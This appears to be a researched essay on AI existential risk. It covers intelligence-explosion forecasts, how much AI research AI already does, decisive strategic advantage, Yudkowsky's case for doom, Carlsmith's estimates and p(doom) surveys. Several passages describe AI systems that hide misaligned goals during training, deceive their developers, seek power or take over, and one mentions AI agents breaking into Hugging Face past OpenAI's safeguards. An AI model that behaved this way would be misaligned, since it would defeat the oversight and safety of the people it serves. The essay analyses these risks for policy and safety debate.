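| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI that can improve itself | Weeks or hours | Likely |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Days or less, or months to years | Likely |
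| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Software soon doubling every few days or faster | 30–60%, if chips stay fixed and people don't intervene |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Automation of AI research | Years of progress in months or less | Possible; no probability given |

Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" refers to the length of the whole event, while Chan and colleagues' "years into months" describes how much progress would fit into a given period. In their calculation, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months, which would take about 40 months at today's rate. That is startlingly fast, but people would have time to notice and discuss it, and it would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. Their wording, "or less", allows for something faster, although they never argue that it would take only hours.

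The change from "likely" to "possible" is just as large. Chan and colleagues write that preliminary evidence suggests automation "could" cause an explosion and that there is "a coherent pathway" to one. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider it far from certain. Some of them may privately think it likely, but "could" was wording that 22 people with different views could accept, much as the signers of the 2023 statement could accept "the risk".

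The paper goes further on consequences, warning that people could lose control of AI systems, with human extinction as the extreme case, and that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. It asks governments to make companies report how much of their research AI is doing, and to develop ways to limit the pace of research and pause particular projects. Those proposals make sense even if an explosion is fairly improbable because, according to the paper, there would be little time to prepare once one began.

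Governments had already taken up the subject. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists a White House national security memorandum and the EU's AI Act among the official texts that identify AI building better AI as a key concern. An international group of experts went further in a statement known as the Beijing consensus, quoted by Field and colleagues: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval."

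### How much AI research AI already does

The subject became urgent in 2026 mainly because of the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. According to GovAI's paper summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

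Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on the definition. Ord uses the term even when people still do almost all the work, so on his definition it began years ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Two economists working on the question complained in a post for METR (2026) that such differences had caused a lot of confusion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that, looking at the same facts, some people see the early stages of Good's feedback loop and others see a useful tool comparable to the spreadsheet.

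Automating a large share of the work can produce only a small gain in speed. Suppose AI finishes 26% of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 74% at their usual pace. The project then takes 74% as long, so progress is only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation is too simple, because people whose tasks are automated can help with the rest, and AI may speed up their work as well. But it helps explain how Anthropic could report such rapid automation and still find no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

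Code is also only one part of research. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Having good ideas may be harder to automate than testing them. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between the two, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part.

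*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the feedback loop. It models the different ways AI can speed up its own development and uses existing data to estimate their combined strength. Its rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, although they appear to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they write that the threshold has not been reached, and they add that newer systems are probably approaching it.

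That conclusion fits the evidence better than either extreme. If the loop were already self-sustaining, Anthropic's pace should be climbing. It would also be odd for a quarter of the company's research to need only high-level supervision if AI were just an ordinary software tool. Extrapolating from "getting stronger" is risky, though. The sceptical Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that progress will stay closer to linear than exponential, because each additional agent brings more repetition and waste.

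The companies expect to automate much more. Lermen (2026) cites Pachocki's prediction of a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark's estimate, from May 2026, of a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. Both men work for companies that benefit from such expectations, and both forecasts are about automation. Even if Clark is right, how fast progress then goes will depend on r. If r is 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, even in an AI industry with no human researchers.

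## One actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage

To take control of the world, one AI project would have to get far ahead of the rest and keep its lead long enough to use it. An intelligence explosion would not be enough by itself, because it would speed up every developer that took part in it, but Bostrom thought a fast transition to superintelligence could produce such a lead. Governments now talk about AI in similar terms, but they mostly fear each other rather than the machine itself, which was Bostrom's main worry.

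### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage, "complete world domination", is demanding. A country that could defeat any other country, but not all of them together, wouldn't meet it. According to a wiki entry titled *decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An actor with such an advantage could use it to become what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

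Bostrom's argument, as KatjaGrace summarizes it, compares the leading project's head start over its nearest rival with the time it needs to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In his historical examples, the head start ranged from a few months to a few years. A project six months ahead would finish a one-week transition before any rival started, but if the transition took ten years, several projects would go through it at once. Bostrom thought that even a rival who started before the leader finished might be too late, because if progress is accelerating, a project only slightly behind can be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

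So the argument depends heavily on speed. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue for the same conclusion from a gradual transition, but Kokotajlo later added a note saying that his original argument had "made a big mistake". A slow transition might still produce a dominant power by some other route, but by his own account this argument failed to show it.

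### An AI, a company or a state

An AI system, a company or a state could each hold the advantage, and the claim means something different in each case.

For an AI system to hold a decisive strategic advantage, people must first lose control of it, and its copies must act together. KatjaGrace notes that AI systems could outperform the rest of humanity combined without any of them being able to dominate, because different owners might control different copies. Bostrom thought that an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post illustrated one reason with a gamble that offers an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed. The United States would probably have declined it, but a machine with no aversion to risk might accept.

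Paul Christiano estimated in the same reading group that a company team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the company wouldn't need to match the whole economy, because controlling the world's armies might be enough, and that it could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that an economically dominant company would be much more likely to have its own assets confiscated.

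Christiano's figure now looks too high, because the leading projects have grown. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By Christiano's reasoning, a company that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredfold jump in productivity. But the growth in spending also strengthens his point about confiscation, because a project of that size is hard to overlook.

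A state already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, and it can take over a company. Bostrom expected large powers to want to monitor or control AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A state could therefore take over a company's lead before the company could use it, unless officials failed to notice what was happening, which he also thought possible.

Some of the people who worry most about superintelligence now pay more attention to the people who would control it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticize the common view that everything depends on whether developers can make AI pursue the right goals. They list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from AI takeover. Making AI perfectly obedient would prevent AI takeover but could increase the danger of human takeover.

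### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At the old rate of progress, the leader is ahead by three months' worth of improvements. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the leader makes thirty months' worth of improvements, measured at the old rate, in the three months the follower takes to reach where the leader was.

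A thirty-month lead would amount to most of the progress AI systems made between 2023 and September 2026. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, while by September 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours to days.

The same multiplication works for measured gaps. Chan and colleagues cite Epoch's May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four months. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

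| Follower | Lag on the calendar | Lag in old-rate progress, at three times the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rival | 3 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Best open models (Epoch) | 4 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| European companies (Negele and colleagues) | 6–12 months | 18–36 months | 60–120 months |

A tenfold pace may be too high an estimate. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. The leader also doesn't get the full benefit immediately. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace takes about 17 months to rise tenfold. At that point, a three-month lead would be worth roughly a year and a half of progress at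 the old rate, because the pace was lower during most of the preceding three months.

In the same calculation, the follower reaches every level three months after the leader, so the leader has only about three months to turn its technical superiority into something the follower can't undo. If progress eventually levels off, as Ord thinks plausible, the technical gap shrinks again as the follower approaches the same ceiling.

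The leader could pull much further ahead if the follower can't automate its research. If the leader progressed at ten times the old rate for a year while the follower stayed at the old rate, the lead would grow by nine years' worth of progress at that old rate. The follower might be unable to automate because it lacks chips, so export controls on chips could matter far more during an intelligence explosion than they do now.

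### From a technical lead to world domination

All of this concerns who has the better AI. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that whoever has the better AI would dominate everyone else, which is harder to defend.

The leader could lose its advantage to theft. Another commenter in the reading group pointed out that a country defecting from a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, whereas one defecting from a shared AI project might only need "to steal some thumb drives". A thief with enough chips to run the stolen model would quickly erase the leader's advantage. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation comes from a competitor, but it is at least plausible, given how much the models are worth.

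The four-month lag of open models also suggests that a lead is hard to keep, but a four-month lead would matter far more if progress sped up. Copying would preserve the balance of power during an intelligence explosion only if it sped up too. The leader could make copying harder by keeping its best system for internal use, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

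Physical production is another obstacle. An AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but an army would still need factories, metals and trained crews to build and use ten thousand of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulation take time. Three months is not long to re-equip an army. Attacks on computer networks need no factory, which may be why cyberspace is their example of where a small lead could become decisive. But defenders can also repair software without a factory, and the paper suggests that attack and defence could keep pace with each other there.

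The leader would also have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. If a rival had 200 warheads and the leader disabled 95% of them, the remaining ten could still destroy several of the leader's largest cities. World domination would require near-perfect success against every hostile nuclear power, and the leader couldn't rehearse it. A superintelligence might manage this by getting into the systems that control the weapons, or by some method nobody has thought of, but an advocate of the claim has to argue for that possibility because it doesn't follow from the size of the technical lead.

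The one good historical test of what a state does with an overwhelming lead is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States had already used two atomic bombs, but it did not conquer the world or even get its way in Europe. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

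In 2014, KatjaGrace's readers argued about whether the United States had been unable to dominate the world or simply unwilling. One thought that the Americans could have achieved world domination by attacking Soviet cities and then rapidly producing more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing huge amounts of territory, industry and manpower to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that, even if the country could have dominated the world this way, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so.

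Both explanations are probably partly true. There were few bombs at first and the Soviet army was very large, but American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to start another war. The precedent is therefore strongest as evidence that a democratic state would not use a decisive lead to rule the world, and weaker as evidence about an AI with no such scruples. Nuclear deterrence might also work differently on an AI, which wouldn't necessarily care about the cities that a government would fear losing, though it would still depend on data centres and power stations.

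The Spanish conquests in America, another example from the reading group, offer a precedent for conquest rather than restraint. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Objectors pointed to the diseases the Spanish brought and the many local people who joined their side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. The Spanish example makes the claim easier to imagine, but the societies they conquered had never encountered their weapons or diseases, whereas an AI developer's closest rivals would be only months behind and would know roughly what it was building.

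### How security policy adopted the claim

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission treated the advantage as a prize for the state that gets there first, and assumed that the winner would control what it had built. Bostrom's concern is that the winner might not control it, and a race would increase that risk by leaving less time for safety. Both the commission and Bostrom think the lead matters enormously, but they recommend nearly opposite policies.

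In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often works for the American military, gave a more cautious account. They listed five national-security problems that artificial general intelligence might cause. One was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to build it a decisive edge. Another was AI systems acting on their own, which is closest to Bostrom's concern that a machine itself could hold power. The rest of the list mainly concerned states and people who might misuse the technology.

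*Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month later, considers the two dangers together. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had not yet joined Meta. They argued against a race modelled on the Manhattan Project because any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect rivals to sabotage it with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. They called this stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would have reason to intervene whether it expected the bid to succeed and give one state dominance or to fail and release a system that nobody controlled.

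This answers Bostrom's argument by denying that the leader would be unopposed. It works only if rivals notice the attempt to gain a decisive advantage in time, know which data centres matter and are willing to risk a war over them. If the decisive period lasts a few months and happens inside one company, noticing in time could be the hardest condition to meet.

Chan and colleagues, whose paper carries 22 names and cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They list states, companies and branches of government among those whose checks on each other might fail. They write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also argue that, within a country, someone with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use targeted persuasion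 on key decision-makers, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power. The summary of the paper on GovAI's website adds that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

These passages describe the impacts as uncertain. They also note that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence has the upper hand could make the world more stable. "Decisive" has a narrower meaning here than in Bostrom's definition, because a lead that settles a contest in cyberspace may fall far short of complete world domination. Readers could easily miss this difference if they remember only that 22 experts endorsed "decisive" leads.

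Europeans have a more modest fear. Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, concluded that artificial general intelligence could fundamentally change the distribution of economic and military power. They saw a risk that Europe would have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and becoming marginal. That would be a serious loss of influence, but many countries have suffered one without any actor conquering the world.

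### The US–China dialogue

By late 2026, President Trump was describing AI as a race. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report, quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Taken literally, this is close to Bostrom's claim, with a state holding the decisive advantage. But the administration now uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI in general, and Trump may only have meant that the technology is very important.

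The same government has agreed to talk to China, its main rival. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But China's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

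The planned US-China AI incident channel is mainly a response to accidents like the Hugging Face attack. Its announced purpose has little to do with preventing either side from gaining a decisive lead. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He thought both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before they tell each other. The channel could still lower the risk of war, because a government that learns of a rogue agent from its rival is less likely to mistake the agent for an attack.

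Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, told a panel that the talks might not go much further because the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both sides then have a reason to refuse limits, since the United States doesn't want to give up its lead and China doesn't want that lead to become permanent.

Events in November fit his description. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he said that the United States "must stay ahead", and he also said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department had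 further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so for now the evidence for it is Bessent's account.

### Acceptance for each holder

The claim has gone furthest in the version with a state as the holder, and the other two versions have much less official support.

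| Who holds the advantage | Who endorses the claim, and in what form | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Individual scientists and executives warn of it; governments warn of loss of control, a weaker claim | Warns |
| A company or small group | Chan and colleagues and a few research groups warn of it | Warns, but not governments |
| A state | The United States restricts chips and says it must stay ahead; the commission recommended a race | Acts, on a weaker form of the claim |

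Grading this claim for an AI system requires distinguishing loss of control from domination. British officials say that AI could escape human oversight, but not that one system would then rule the world. Wang came closer to that claim when he wrote against a "handover" of society to AI, but he was describing something people might let happen gradually, whereas Bostrom's machine takes power through an overwhelming lead.

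Lawmakers have given the least attention to the possibility that a company gains the advantage. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, doesn't cover an executive who uses an obedient model, under his own close supervision, to gain power over a government. Officials may think this is far-fetched, or assume that a government can always take over a company within its borders. That assumption is reasonable today, but it would be least reliable in the situation Bostrom described, where the company has a system that can out-plan the officials trying to confiscate it.

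Governments have acted on the concern that a rival state could gain an advantage from AI. The United States restricts chip exports even though the controls cost American chip companies sales. But the controls don't show that anyone in Washington expects a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Governments have long tried to keep advanced military technology from their rivals, and an ordinary edge in intelligence or weapons is reason enough to do so.

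## Near-certain doom and the call for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, people will lose control of it and everyone will die, no matter which country or company builds it first. Few institutions besides their own accept this. But their proposal to stop building superintelligence has gained supporters who think the danger is much smaller, including employees of the leading AI companies and members of Congress.

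### The first critical try

Yudkowsky laid out the technical case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Much of the list depends on the ideas that people will get only one attempt to make such a system safe and that training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers want.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from what he calls the "first critical try". Developers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like, but at some point they will switch on one strong enough to kill everyone, and everything they have learned has to work on it the first time. Engineers normally learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next model is safer. If a misaligned system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people could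 learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error if they had a century and unlimited retries. In the edition on MIRI's website, he writes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let them do it in six months.

His claim about training goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers score what a system does and adjust it until the scores improve.
2. Many different goals would make a system behave well in training. It might want what its developers want, or it might only want high scores. It might also want something else entirely and behave well because it knows they are watching.
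3. The scores look the same in each case, and nobody can yet look inside the system to check which goal it has.
4. Once the system is far more capable, or has options it never had in training, those goals lead to different actions.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whichever of our ancestors left the most descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and company rather than the most descendants, and who eventually invented contraception. He infers that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its plans fail, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training.

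Yudkowsky argues that testing weaker systems first could miss bad goals, because some problems, such as deliberate deception, appear only in systems capable of them, and a fix that works on a weak system may break in a much stronger one. He also doubts that one careful company could save everyone by holding back, because he expects five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first developer to gain it.

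He is pessimistic even though his standard of safety is low. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that losing control is the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their own work will destroy the world, consider the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but think it offers too little evidence.

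Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes one of the weaker objections. It argues that language models only predict text, and that an AI agent's goals and plans come from conventional software that people can understand. This poorly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which worked out their plans in their own chains of thought.

The comparison with evolution is easier to attack. Natural selection has no foresight and included no check on what our ancestors wanted, whereas developers can try a model in thousands of unfamiliar situations and retrain it if they dislike the results. Yudkowsky answers that evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. But one case shows only that goals can diverge from what training rewarded, and gives little idea of how often they will.

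The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. OpenAI's training had strengthened habits that nobody wanted, as Yudkowsky would expect. But those habits were discovered in systems far too weak to kill everyone, so developers could study the failure. The two sides disagree mainly about how much people can learn from such failures about much stronger systems.

### What near-certainty requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks a similar argument into six conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith was then working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

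| Condition, by 2070 | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive systems that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
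| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he put low and high guesses into the original chain, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Yudkowsky has criticized this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so the overall probability falls as they add steps. They may also underestimate how much the early steps, if true, would change their view of the later ones. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false. Carlsmith discussed all three problems and described his figure as a lower bound. He also tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was already used to thinking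 in terms of the original six.

Carlsmith's 5% allows for a sizeable chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, while the claim of near-certain doom assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A fairer comparison leaves out his first two conditions. The other four multiply to about 10%. For their product to reach 95%, the four probabilities would have to average nearly 99%, and Carlsmith gave two of them only 40%.

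It also helps to count the ways people might survive. Suppose somebody does build superintelligence with present methods. At least five things could still save humanity:

- Training happens to produce goals that are good enough.
- Developers find the serious flaws in weaker systems and fix them in time.
- Weaker systems that people can trust help them align the stronger ones.
- A misaligned system tries to take power and fails.
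- It succeeds but leaves some people alive.

Everyone dies only if all five ways to survive fail. If the five are independent, a 95% probability of doom requires each to have only about a 1% chance of working, because 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95. If each had a 10% chance instead, the probability of doom would be 59%.

Yudkowsky would deny that the five are independent. If nobody knows how to shape an AI's goals, the first three could easily fail together, and a system clever enough to hide its goals may also be clever enough to win a fight. In the extreme case, where all five succeed or fail together, a 95% chance of doom leaves each a 5% chance of success. That is less strict, but still requires great confidence about several hard questions at once. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because the book doesn't settle three of these questions: how hard alignment is, whether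 a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The argument about a first critical try is a good reason to worry about all three, but it isn't strong enough to justify a 95% chance of doom.

### What surveys and forecasters say

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures are hard to compare because they refer to different outcomes, periods or conditions.

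The most widely cited survey figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5% or 10% for all three versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years.

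The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave high numbers, but few of them can have been close to certain. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. Even if everyone else in that half had answered exactly 5% and the lower half had answered zero, no more than about 16% of respondents could have answered 90% or higher without raising the mean above 16.2%. The true share is surely well below that, since many people gave answers in between.

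Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions. The similar medians don't rule out this problem, because every version mentioned extinction, which may have made it seem more likely. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI, few were concerned about an existential threat. Both results could be right, because a researcher might give extinction a 5% chance when asked directly and still worry more about misinformation.

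Estimates depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Those models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

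Some much higher probability estimates are for disasters far smaller than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 70%. The casualty threshold is close to the one in California's law, and is too low for these forecasts to indicate much about the risk of extinction.

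*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the probability of doom and warns that these people define doom differently. The estimates range from less than 0.01%, from LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's is more than 95%. Dan Hendrycks, who organized the 2023 extinction statement, is listed at more than 80%, but people could sign the statement without agreeing with that estimate.

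### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" this decade. He wrote "could" and gave no probability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but didn't call it fake.

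Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He gave his own estimate, not Anthropic's, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, he considers the risk from current models low and worries about a superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement.

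The size of the audience was new, but the number itself mostly was not. Hinton had given a similar number years before, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with the 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

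Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the reaction. Many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity prices, so they were more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. The reaction may also have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Leike's.

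Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, as some had in 2023. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, which is good evidence against that motive in his case. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, which was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. But telling investors that the company had no plan for its most dangerous future product would be unlikely to raise the share price.

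### Christiano's coin flip

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in a series hosted by Hinton. Speaking only for himself, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously headed safety at the American government's main AI agency.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the American military. He thinks many people could well die during a takeover or soon afterwards. But his definition doesn't require anyone to die, and he thinks the end of human self-government would be terrible even if everyone survived.

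His most quoted estimate, that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since only the first assumes the fastest possible development.

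Turning a takeover estimate into an extinction estimate means multiplying it by the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. If that chance were one in five, a figure used here only for illustration, a 50% risk of takeover would mean a 10% risk of extinction. Christiano himself said that no one can derive such numbers from a model or a record of similar events.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
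|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction | Within 30 years | None | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | Over 10% |
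| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% |

None of these people is near Yudkowsky's figure.

### The case for a very low estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability. Christiano agrees that there is no such record but thinks a subjective estimate is still worth giving.

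Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also explains why they expect less danger. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. If organizations adopt AI as slowly, people will have time to discover its failures and correct them. They also expect ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring a system and limiting its permissions, to keep people in control even if its goals are imperfect.

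This is a serious alternative to Yudkowsky's view because it denies that everything depends on one critical attempt. It is less convincing about what happens inside AI companies, which can use new systems for their own research long before the rest of the economy adopts them. OpenAI's safeguards against its own agents also failed for days in July 2026, though people eventually stopped the attack.

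LeCun's estimate is low for a different reason. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, so an intelligent machine would have no such urge unless people built it in. Omohundro and Bostrom had already answered this argument, since the machines they described seek power only because it is useful for other goals. Other researchers put the risk near zero because they don't think the field is on a path to superintelligence.

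Each of these arguments could reasonably bring someone's estimate well below 10%. An estimate below 0.01% needs more support. Five conditions with a 16% chance each multiply to about 0.01% only if they are independent, and the conditions for an AI catastrophe are probably linked. For example, if LeCun is wrong about how soon machines will surpass people, he has less reason to trust that people could correct them in time.

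### How the call for a ban spread

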